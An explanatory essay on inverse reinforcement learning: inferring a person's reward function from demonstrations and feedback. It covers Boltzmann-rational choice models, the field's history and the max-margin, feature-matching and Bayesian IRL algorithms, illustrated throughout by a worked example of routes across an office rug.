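# Inverse reinforcement learning from human teaching signals: how a machine infers what a person wants from demonstrations and feedback

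## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does. The input is a record of behaviour, such as the routes that drivers took. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, chosen so that the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to score well. This is the inverse of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward, usually by trial and error.

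Many people outside computer science face the same problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who sees which treatments physicians pick, and an engineer who watches expert drivers in traffic. Each has a log of situations and decisions, but none of the logs records how much the decision-maker liked the result.

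Engineers want to infer reward functions from behaviour mostly because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested motorway. A designer could give the car +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to that of the car beside it and −1 for each action that does the reverse. But the car also has to leave a safe gap behind the car in front without cutting in too close to the car behind, and each added requirement means more tuning of the numbers. A machine could instead infer the reward function from recordings of people merging, which already exist.

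### A walk across an office

One small example will serve for the whole subject. A person walks from the door of an office to a desk and can go three ways. Route A takes 4 steps, 2 of them on a rug. Route B goes round the rug in 6 steps, and route C wanders round the far side of the room in 10. Every step costs 1 and every rug cell costs a further $w$, so the reward of a route is

$$-(\text{steps}) - w \times (\text{rug cells}).$$

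The learner, the machine doing the inferring, knows the floor plan and this formula. It does not know $w$, which measures how much the person minds stepping on the rug. The person either doesn't mind at all ($w = 0$) or minds a lot ($w = 3$).

| Route | Steps | Rug cells | Reward if $w = 0$ | Reward if $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −4 | −10 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

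Route A is best for someone who doesn't care about the rug. For someone who does, crossing two rug cells carries a penalty of 6, which is more than the penalty for the detour's two extra steps, so route B is best. Route C is worse than B in both cases.

### The model underneath

Most methods describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, a model of a series of choices in which each one affects what comes next. It consists of a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; a reward function $r(s, a)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the office, a state is the cell the person stands on, an action is a step to a neighbouring cell, and every step succeeds. The reward $r(s,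 a)$ is −1 for a step onto bare floor and $-1 - w$ for a step onto the rug.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Routes A, B and C are three trajectories. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task.

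The discounted return of a trajectory adds up its rewards, with later ones weighing less:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 0$, the penalties for the four steps of route A would add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, about 3.4 instead of 4. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. The walk to the desk ends, so the example uses $\gamma = 1$ and the table shows undiscounted totals.

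Two more quantities come up constantly. The value function $V$ is the return that a person can expect from a given state onwards while following policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The action-value function $Q$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed in advance. It is the reward for that action plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

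$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

Suppose the three routes split at the door and nobody turns back. For a person with $w = 3$ who walks as well as possible after the first step, the first step has a $Q$ of −10 towards A, −6 towards B and −10 towards C. The value of standing at the door is the largest of the three, −6. With $w = 0$, that value would be −4. $Q$ is useful for inference because it gives the value of a single action with all its consequences included, and an observer sees single actions.

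### From reward to behaviour, and back

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest value, given all five parts of the decision process. In the office example, this is trivial because we only have to put in $w$ and choose the largest of three totals. In larger problems, a computer uses the equations above to improve its estimates of $V$ or $Q$ until they agree with each other, and then picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

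In the inverse problem, the learner is given the same decision process without its reward function, along with a set of demonstrations. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Suppose the learner sees the person take route B. That route would waste two steps if $w$ were 0 but is the best one if $w$ is 3, so the learner concludes that $w$ is 3.

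That inference implicitly assumed that the person takes the best available route. Some assumption of this kind is always necessary. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without assuming something about how the two are related. But the assumption of perfect choice fails if the person takes route C even once, because none of the candidate values of $w$ can explain that choice. This is one reason why most current methods instead assume a noisy chooser, usually one whose probability of picking an option grows exponentially with the option's reward (Boltzmann-rational choice). The inference was also clear-cut because the learner had only two candidate values of $w$. If $w$ could have taken any value, seeing the person take route B would have shown only that it was at least 1. This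 is an example of a general problem in which many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers were the first to study this problem. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a problem, and looked for the criterion that would lead to that policy. They found solutions in some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) gave the problem its classic form: given a control law, "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". A control law is a policy, and a performance index plays the part of the reward. Kalman solved the problem completely for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, a single control variable and a quadratic loss. In that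 class, a stable control law is optimal for some index if and only if feedback does not amplify the effect of variations in the system's components at any frequency.

Kalman studied the inverse problem for machines, and a year later Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied it to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, they asked what, if anything, a human operator at the controls is optimising. They objected that engineers using the forward approach would try one performance index after another until the resulting system looked good, so the real criterion was the engineer's judgement. They also saw that the inverse problem needs restrictions, because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function if the choice is unrestricted. Their results were inconclusive. Some of the published mathematical models of human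 operators didn't fit the theory, although a few trends in the data agreed with the idea that operators optimise.

Economists developed their own approach to this problem, called the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models. These models describe people who repeatedly choose from a list of options while looking ahead. In 1987, John Rust supplied a standard method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, which guesses the preferences, solves the person's whole decision problem under that guess, checks how probable the observed choices would then be, and adjusts the guess. Kang proves that the usual economic model and a leading machine-learning model predict exactly the same behaviour once their scales match. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to private shocks that an outsider can't see, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to a built-in preference for variety.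 No amount of data on states and actions could settle which explanation is right.

In machine learning the problem dates from a three-page abstract, Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell was thinking of models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward is difficult for a scientist to specify in advance. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, he already observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and offered three procedures for choosing one. Their first motive was scientific and followed from Russell's abstract, to find out which reward a natural system, such as a foraging bee, is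 optimising. Their second was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert. Arora and Doshi cite helicopter flight as the early success that drew attention to the field. The learner inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward then taught a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

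### Why not just copy the behaviour?

A machine can learn a skill without inferring a reward. It can learn the policy directly, by training on pairs of states and actions until it predicts what the expert would do. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. The method doesn't require solving a decision problem, and Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't need to assume the expert's actions are optimal. A good copy of the expert's behaviour is often enough while conditions stay as they were during the recording.

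Copying behaviour and inferring a reward function can lead to different actions when conditions change. Suppose the person in the office always takes route B, and one learner copies the route while another infers that $w$ is 3. Then somebody removes the rug. The first learner still takes the 6-step detour around where the rug was, because it learned the route but not the reason for it. The second learner applies the same reward function to the new floor plan, gets −4, −6 and −10 for the three routes, and takes A, as the person now would.

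Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason, and Rawat and Rust give an example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly varied. A statistical summary of how Danes buy cars is therefore almost no help in predicting what they would do under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated the preferences behind the purchases and trades that people made under the high tax, then calculated what people with those preferences would do under other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results hold only as far as the estimated preferences are right and stay the same when the tax changes.

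Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, make the general claim that a reward function transfers more readily than a policy. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays the same and the machine only has to plan again. If the new environment has states that the old one lacked, the learner has to extend the reward to cover them. The claim seems right, but extending the reward may be harder than it sounds, because a learner can't work out the penalty for wet paint from the penalty for a rug cell.

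Copying can also do better than inferring a reward. Suppose the person took route B for the view from the window and didn't mind the rug. A learner whose only explanation for detours is the rug would still infer that $w$ is 3, and would switch to route A once the rug was gone. The person would keep taking route B, and so would the copy. Inferring a reward beats copying only when the learner has the reason for the behaviour roughly right, which depends on what it assumed about how people choose.

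## How does a human choice become evidence about reward?

A learner's assumption about how people choose has to be precise enough to give the probability of the person's action under each reward function the learner is considering. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single way to calculate this probability for almost any human signal, from a demonstration to a push on a robot's arm. They treat the signal as a choice from a set of options and assume that the person tends to choose options with high reward.

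The learner first needs a choice set, $\mathcal{C}$, the options it assumes the person had. If someone shows the person two routes and asks which is better, the choice set is those two routes. If the person just walks to the desk, the learner has to assume a choice set, usually every route the person could have walked. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get this implicit choice set wrong because it never observes it.

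The learner also needs a grounding, $\psi$, which maps each option to the trajectories it stands for, because a reward function can score a trajectory but can't directly score a sentence or the press of an off switch. A route is already a trajectory, so it maps to itself. Pressing the off switch maps to the robot's motion so far, followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone maps to the robot's planned trajectory. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that stopping has a higher reward than carrying on.

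The last part is the rule for choosing. Write $r(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory. When each option grounds to one trajectory, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

If an option stands for several possible trajectories, their expected reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. This model is called Boltzmann-rational choice, and according to *Human irrationality* (2021) it is the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose completely at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

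It helps to look at the odds between two options, because the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \exp\Big(\beta \, \big[r(\psi(c_1)) - r(\psi(c_2))\big]\Big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, an option that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that is better by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely.

The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior $P(r)$, its degree of belief in each reward function before seeing the choice, and multiplies it by the probability of the choice under that reward function:

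$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) \, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c^* \mid r', \mathcal{C}) \, P(r')}.$$

The result, the posterior, is the learner's belief after seeing the choice.

### The office example in numbers

Suppose the person takes route B, the learner thought $w = 0$ and $w = 3$ equally likely beforehand, and $\beta$ is 1. The choice set is the three routes, and each route grounds to itself. The two likelihoods are

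$$P(B \mid w = 0) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6} + e^{-10}} \approx 0.119, \qquad P(B \mid w = 3) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-10} + e^{-6} + e^{-10}} \approx 0.965.$$

Since the prior is even, the posterior probability that $w$ is 3 is 0.965 / (0.965 + 0.119), or about 0.89. The person probably minds the rug, but there is about a 0.11 probability that they don't and took a slightly longer route anyway.

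How much it should conclude depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Probability of B if $w = 0$ | Probability of B if $w = 3$ | Posterior for $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.427 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.965 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the person is so erratic that route B is only slightly more probable for someone who minds the rug than for someone who doesn't. The walk is the same in all four rows, which differ only in how erratic the learner assumes the person to be.

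Route C, which no value of $w$ could explain under perfect choice, is now merely improbable. With $\beta = 1$, its probability is 0.002 if $w$ is 0 and 0.018 if $w$ is 3, which gives a posterior of 0.89 again. Route C is exactly as informative as route B because the rewards of B and C don't depend on $w$, so the learner finds out from either choice only that the person passed up route A.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their likelihoods, assuming that the signals are independent once the reward is known. A second walk along route B would raise the posterior from 0.89 to 0.985. A walk along route A instead would lower it to 0.14, because someone with $w = 3$ would very rarely cross the rug.

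As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probabilities turn into constraints. Only the options with the highest reward keep any probability, so the choice tells the learner that

$$r(\psi(c^*)) \geq r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

This is the perfect chooser again. If the person walks route B, the comparison with route A becomes $-6 \geq -4 - 2w$, so $w$ is at least 1, as before.

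There is a catch in the meaning of $\beta$. The formula contains $\beta$ and the reward only as a product, and

$$\beta \times r = 2\beta \times \frac{r}{2}.$$

Suppose the penalty for each step is 0.5 instead of 1, the extra penalty for each rug cell is halved, and $\beta$ is 2. The exponents for the three routes are still −4, −6 and −10 if the person doesn't mind the rug, and −10, −6 and −10 if they do, so every probability stays the same. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choices can identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, and that a claim about the right value of $\beta$ has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the reward. In the office example, setting the penalty for a step to 1 fixes that scale.

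### Why an exponential?

Plenty of formulas would make better options more probable, so this one needs some defence. Pitis gives an argument from consistency. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards, whatever else is on offer. (Psychologists and economists call the second half of this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, after work by Duncan Luce in 1959.) Let $f(d)$ be the odds when the difference is $d$. For someone with $w = 0$, route A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 4. The odds of A against C have to equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so $f(6) = f(2) \times f(4)$. In general,

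$$f(d_1 + d_2) = f(d_1)\, f(d_2),$$

and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference would do.

Pitis offers these conditions as a standard for how a machine should choose, so the argument doesn't show that people choose this way. The three main justifications for that claim about people differ considerably on where the randomness comes from.

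Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for nearly the best option. They assume only that the person's average reward falls short of the maximum by some amount $\epsilon$. Many probability distributions over the options fit that description, and Jeon and colleagues pick the one with maximum entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how spread out a distribution is, so maximising it avoids building in any further assumption about which mistakes the person makes. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the constraint on the average reward and another, $\lambda$, to the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

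$$-\log p_c - 1 + \beta \, r(\psi(c)) + \lambda = 0,$$

which makes $p_c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))$. For a given reward and choice set, each $\epsilon$ corresponds to one $\beta$, and a larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$. An office worker with $w = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ loses an average of 0.14 steps' worth of reward per walk, compared with 2.29 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

This derivation was inspired by Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. It captures the idea only loosely, because Simon's satisficer rejects every option below a threshold, while the constraint here applies only to the average. In a related derivation by Ortega and Braun, which *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, the person begins indifferent between the options and has a limited amount of energy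 to investigate which ones are good. The Boltzmann formula then describes the best they can do, and $\beta$ measures the energy available.

In the random-utility model of economics, the person makes no mistakes at all. The economists' private shocks enter as an extra reward, $\varepsilon(a)$, for each option. In the version that Rawat and Rust set out for sequential choices, the person picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If these shocks are independent and follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale $\sigma$, the choices look random to the observer, with probabilities

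$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}.$$

This is the same formula with $\beta = 1/\sigma$, applied to single actions and their future consequences. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the extreme-value assumption is restrictive. It is attractive partly because it is convenient, since normally distributed shocks give no such closed formula and need much more computation.

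Error and hidden reasons lead to identical choice probabilities, but they disagree about how well the person is doing. Take someone who doesn't mind the rug, with $\beta = 1$. They take route B about 12% of the time. If this is error, their walks have an average reward of −4.25, and a helpful machine would steer them towards route A, which scores −4. If they have reasons that the observer can't see, such as a colleague to greet on the way, then steering them would make them worse off. Counting those reasons, their average is

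$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_c \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big) \approx -3.87,$$

which is better than taking route A every time. Routes alone can't settle which is the case, and this seems like a serious gap for a machine that has to decide whether to correct a person's deviations or respect them.

The third justification comes from cognitive science, where the formula is part of a theory of how people infer what others want. When we watch someone walk around a rug, we conclude that they want to avoid it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in a 2009 paper that Jeon and colleagues cite, explained this as inverse planning, in which the onlooker assumes that the other person plans fairly rationally and works backwards from their actions to their goal. In such models, the noise is part of what the onlooker assumes about the walker. If people reason this way, a machine that uses the formula will tend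 to reach the same conclusions as a human onlooker. That is useful for a machine that works with people, but the human onlooker might also be wrong about the walker.

Pitis counts six independent axiomatic derivations of the exponential formula from economics, psychology and information theory. I think this agreement is a good reason to try the exponential first. It is weaker evidence about how people choose, because several of the derivations rely on the same independence condition, which people can violate.

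### What the model takes for granted

The update from one walk to a posterior of 0.89 relied on five assumptions:

- The learner knows the options the person had in mind.
- The learner knows what the person believed about where each option led.
- The person's reward function stays fixed while the learner collects its evidence.
- The learner knows $\beta$.
- The person's choices get less noisy as the stakes grow.

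In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), one referee asked how well the choice formula predicts people's choices in experiments, since the framework depends on it, and how much harm a wrong value of $\beta$ does. The answers are mixed.

Even when the options are known, the Boltzmann formula counts two nearly identical ones separately. Suppose route B comes in two versions that differ by a single cell, and the learner lists both. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior for $w = 3$ after a walk along either version drops from 0.89 to 0.82, although nothing about the person or the room has changed. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose as the formula predicts. They asked 80 people recruited online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a good path on the left, its mirror image on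 the right, and a bad path included to catch inattentive participants. In this group, 47.5% chose left. Another group saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and just as short. The formula predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, but 41% still chose left.

Bobu and colleagues also tested a model that reduces the weight of each path according to how many similar ones there are. It predicted 47.5%, which wasn't significantly different from the result. The second group had only 37 people, so this is weak evidence for the new model, but the Boltzmann prediction did differ significantly from the result. This matters a lot for a learner that watches movement, because a room contains a continuum of slightly different paths and somebody has to decide which ones count as different.

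The assumptions of known beliefs and a fixed reward have even less support. A person who wrongly thinks route A is blocked will avoid it whether or not they mind the rug, and the learner will attribute the avoidance to $w$. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite extensive psychological research showing that people misjudge high and low probabilities and choose differently when the same options are described differently. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences shift over time and between contexts. Even someone with stable tastes may still be discovering them. A newcomer to the office might cross the rug for a week before realising how much they dislike it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality describes someone who can't perfectly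 optimise a reward, not someone who is still learning what the reward is. It instead models the person as choosing according to an estimate of their own reward that becomes more accurate over time.

The assumption about $\beta$ is less of a problem, because researchers can measure $\beta$. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that most earlier work set $\beta$ to 1 or some other default. They instead asked the person to pursue a reward function that the learner already knew, which fixes the reward's scale, and then found the $\beta$ that made the person's responses most probable. In simulated grid worlds, 20 responses (five for each of four known reward functions) gave a fitted $\beta$ that worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the simulated person was very noisy. Fitting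 $\beta$ also improved reward learning in a study with real people, whose errors didn't follow the Boltzmann pattern. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own, which may not always be true.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating $\beta$ is much worse than underestimating it. The table above shows why. Suppose the person doesn't mind the rug and took route B absent-mindedly. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ gives the wrong value of $w$ a probability of 0.55 and can easily recover, while one that assumes $\beta = 3$ gives it 0.998. When the person really does choose perfectly, too low a $\beta$ does little harm, because the true reward still fits the choices at least as well as any other. So a learner with no good estimate should err on the low side. A single $\beta$ may also be too crude, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by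 Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it to give less weight to comparisons that bias has probably distorted.

The last assumption, that noise shrinks as the stakes grow, is the most plausible of the five as a rough tendency. If the penalty for every step and rug cell doubled, a person with $w = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ would take route A 98% of the time instead of 88%. People do seem more careful when mistakes matter more, and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have widely used the Boltzmann model to explain how people bet. But random-utility models with other kinds of shocks have the same tendency, so it isn't a reason to prefer the exponential. In the model's exact form, only the difference in reward counts, so two extra steps are as noticeable on a walk of 400 steps as on a walk of 4. I doubt that this is true of most people.

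Some errors are systematic, so they don't shrink with more observations. Suppose someone who doesn't mind the rug takes route B every morning out of habit. Each walk multiplies the odds in favour of $w = 3$ by about 8 when $\beta$ is 1, so after ten mornings the learner is over a billion to one in favour of the wrong answer, because it counts one habit as ten independent pieces of evidence. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) replaces the formula with a model in which a person can be wrong in the same way repeatedly, and this model predicted human behaviour better in the paper's experiments. The paper also argues that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain what people do when the reward is known, a learner can't use it to recover the correct reward from what they do.

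## How is a reward computed from demonstrations?

The Bayesian update in the office example was easy because there were only two candidate values of $w$ and three routes. Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards and too many routes to list, so the learner needs a search procedure. Most current methods build on four procedures published between 2000 and 2010.

These procedures usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measured properties, called features:

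$$r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

A programmer chooses the features $\phi$, and the learner looks for the weights $\theta$. A trajectory's feature counts are the discounted sum of its features, $f(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)$, and its return is $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$. In the office, the features are steps and rug cells, so route A has feature counts (4, 2) and the weights are $(-1, -w)$.

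### Making the demonstrated route win by a margin

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a person who chooses perfectly and whose action in every state is known. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write the rewards of all the states as a vector $R$. If $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, the values of the states satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal if switching to another action never leads to better states on average. For every action $a$, this means

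$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

These inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards and have many solutions. One is $R = 0$, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the person's actions outperform the next-best actions by the widest gap. They also limit the size of the rewards, since otherwise the learner could widen the gap by multiplying every reward by ten. The result is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

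Suppose the person always takes route B and the penalty for a step is fixed at 1. Route B beats A by $2w - 2$ and beats C by 4. The gap between B and the second-best route is the smaller of these two numbers, so it grows with $w$ until $w$ is 3 and then stays at 4. A small penalty on large rewards breaks the tie among values of $w$ from 3 up and gives $w = 3$.

The number 3 comes from the length of route C, so this is less of a success than it looks. If C took 20 steps instead of 10, B would beat it by 14 and the same rule would give $w = 8$. The estimate of how much the person minds the rug would then depend on a route almost nobody would take. Maximising the gap conveniently gives a single answer, but there is no particular reason to expect that answer to be the true reward.

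The rule also fails if the person is inconsistent. If they take route A one day in ten, only $w = 1$ makes both routes optimal, and the gap is then zero. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, dealt with this by letting demonstrations miss the margin at a price. For each demonstration $\tau_i$, they require

$$\theta \cdot f(\tau_i) + \zeta_i \;\geq\; \max_{\tau} \big[\theta \cdot f(\tau) + L(\tau, \tau_i)\big],$$

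and choose the weights that minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a multiple of the average slack, $\zeta_i$. The loss $L$ measures how much a rival trajectory differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the cells they don't share. A rival that differs by one cell only has to lose by a little, while one on the far side of the room has to lose by more.

To fit the weights, the learner repeatedly uses an ordinary route planner to find the rival route that comes closest to outscoring the demonstration, then moves the weights towards the demonstration's feature counts and away from the rival's. This method works wherever a fast planner exists. Ratliff and colleagues applied it to outdoor mobile robots. Designers often know what such a robot should do but find it much harder to write down costs that would make the robot do it.

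A serious weakness is that the method makes little use of how often the person does each thing. If $L$ is 1 for any two different routes and slack counts for much more than the size of the weights, the total slack is smallest at $w = 1.5$, where B beats A by exactly 1. This holds whether the person takes B nine times and A once, or B six times and A four times. But someone who crosses the rug four days in ten presumably minds it less than someone who crosses it one day in ten.

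Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin methods work poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This is common because people make mistakes and the features never capture everything they care about. Maximum margin planning also predicts only a best route, not the probability that the person will take it.

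### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set an easier goal than recovering the person's true reward. They wanted a policy that would do as well as the person under that reward, even if the learner never found out what it was.

This is possible because the reward is linear in the features. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the average feature counts of a policy $\pi$, and let $\mu_E$ be the person's averages. The value of any policy is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the person's true weights are $\theta^*$, with length at most 1, then

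$$\big|\theta^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - \theta^* \cdot \mu_E\big| \;\leq\; \lVert\theta^*\rVert \, \lVert\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert \;\leq\; \lVert\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a learner whose average feature counts are within $\epsilon$ of the person's gets a return within $\epsilon$ of the person's, whatever the true weights are.

Suppose the person takes route B nine times and route A once, averaging 5.8 steps and 0.2 rug cells. A learner that also takes A a tenth of the time has the same averages, so both have an average reward of $-5.8 - 0.2w$. Their rewards are equal for any value of $w$, so the learner can do as well as the person without knowing $w$.

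The algorithm reaches such a policy in rounds. In each, it looks for a reward under which the person does better than every policy found so far, and stops if the person's advantage is tiny. Otherwise, it solves the forward problem for that reward, adds the resulting policy to its collection and starts another round. At the end, it mixes the policies in the collection, choosing one at random at the start of each trajectory.

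Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, in which the new reward weights are the person's averages minus those of the current mixture. The table shows this version applied to the office, with the learner starting from route A, whose averages are (4, 2). In each round, the learner adds the best route under the new weights to the mixture, in the proportion that brings the mixture's averages closest to the person's.

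| Round | Distance to the person's averages | Reward per step | Reward per rug cell | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | +1.80 | −1.80 | C |
| 2 | 1.14 | −0.36 | −1.08 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.22 | +0.03 | A |
| 4 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | B |

The mixture gets closer to the person's behaviour, but the weights change erratically. In the first round, the learner tries a reward for taking extra steps, and in the third it tries a small reward for walking on the rug. These weights show the direction in which the mixture is still wrong, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of what the person wants. Abbeel and Ng say their guarantees depend only on matching the counts.

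The guarantees are strong. With $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, it is enough to see

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to come within $\epsilon$ of the person's return with probability $1 - \delta$. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, the learner needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than three methods that copied actions. One of those methods moved at random in any cell the expert hadn't visited. The other two applied a single rule to each block of 16 by 16 cells, which was too crude ever to match the expert.

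Abbeel and Ng also tested their algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible. After running the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style, they picked a policy by inspection, and all five policies resembled their demonstrations. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the style that avoided them and +0.234 for the style that sought them. These signs fit the two styles, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

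But a learner that matches the person's feature counts also copies their mistakes. If the true $w$ is 3, the one walk in ten across the rug is an error, and the learner repeats it instead of taking route B every time. If somebody removes the rug, the mixture of routes is no more useful than a direct copy of the person's behavior. Ziebart and colleagues add that matching is ambiguous, since many mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts and Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing between them.

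### Keeping every reward that might be right

Both of these approaches end with one answer and no indication of how sure the learner should be. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the learner should instead keep a probability distribution over rewards. They apply the Boltzmann formula to each action. If the person took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, then

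$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a)\big)},$$

where $Q^*$ is the action-value function of the best policy under $r$. They multiply the probabilities because they assume that the person's policy stays fixed, so each action depends only on the current state.

Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator as a constant in their posterior, although it depends on the reward. In the office example, dropping it would remove all the evidence about $w$. Route B has a reward of −6 for every $w$, so the numerator never changes, and only the denominator reflects how attractive the alternatives would have been.

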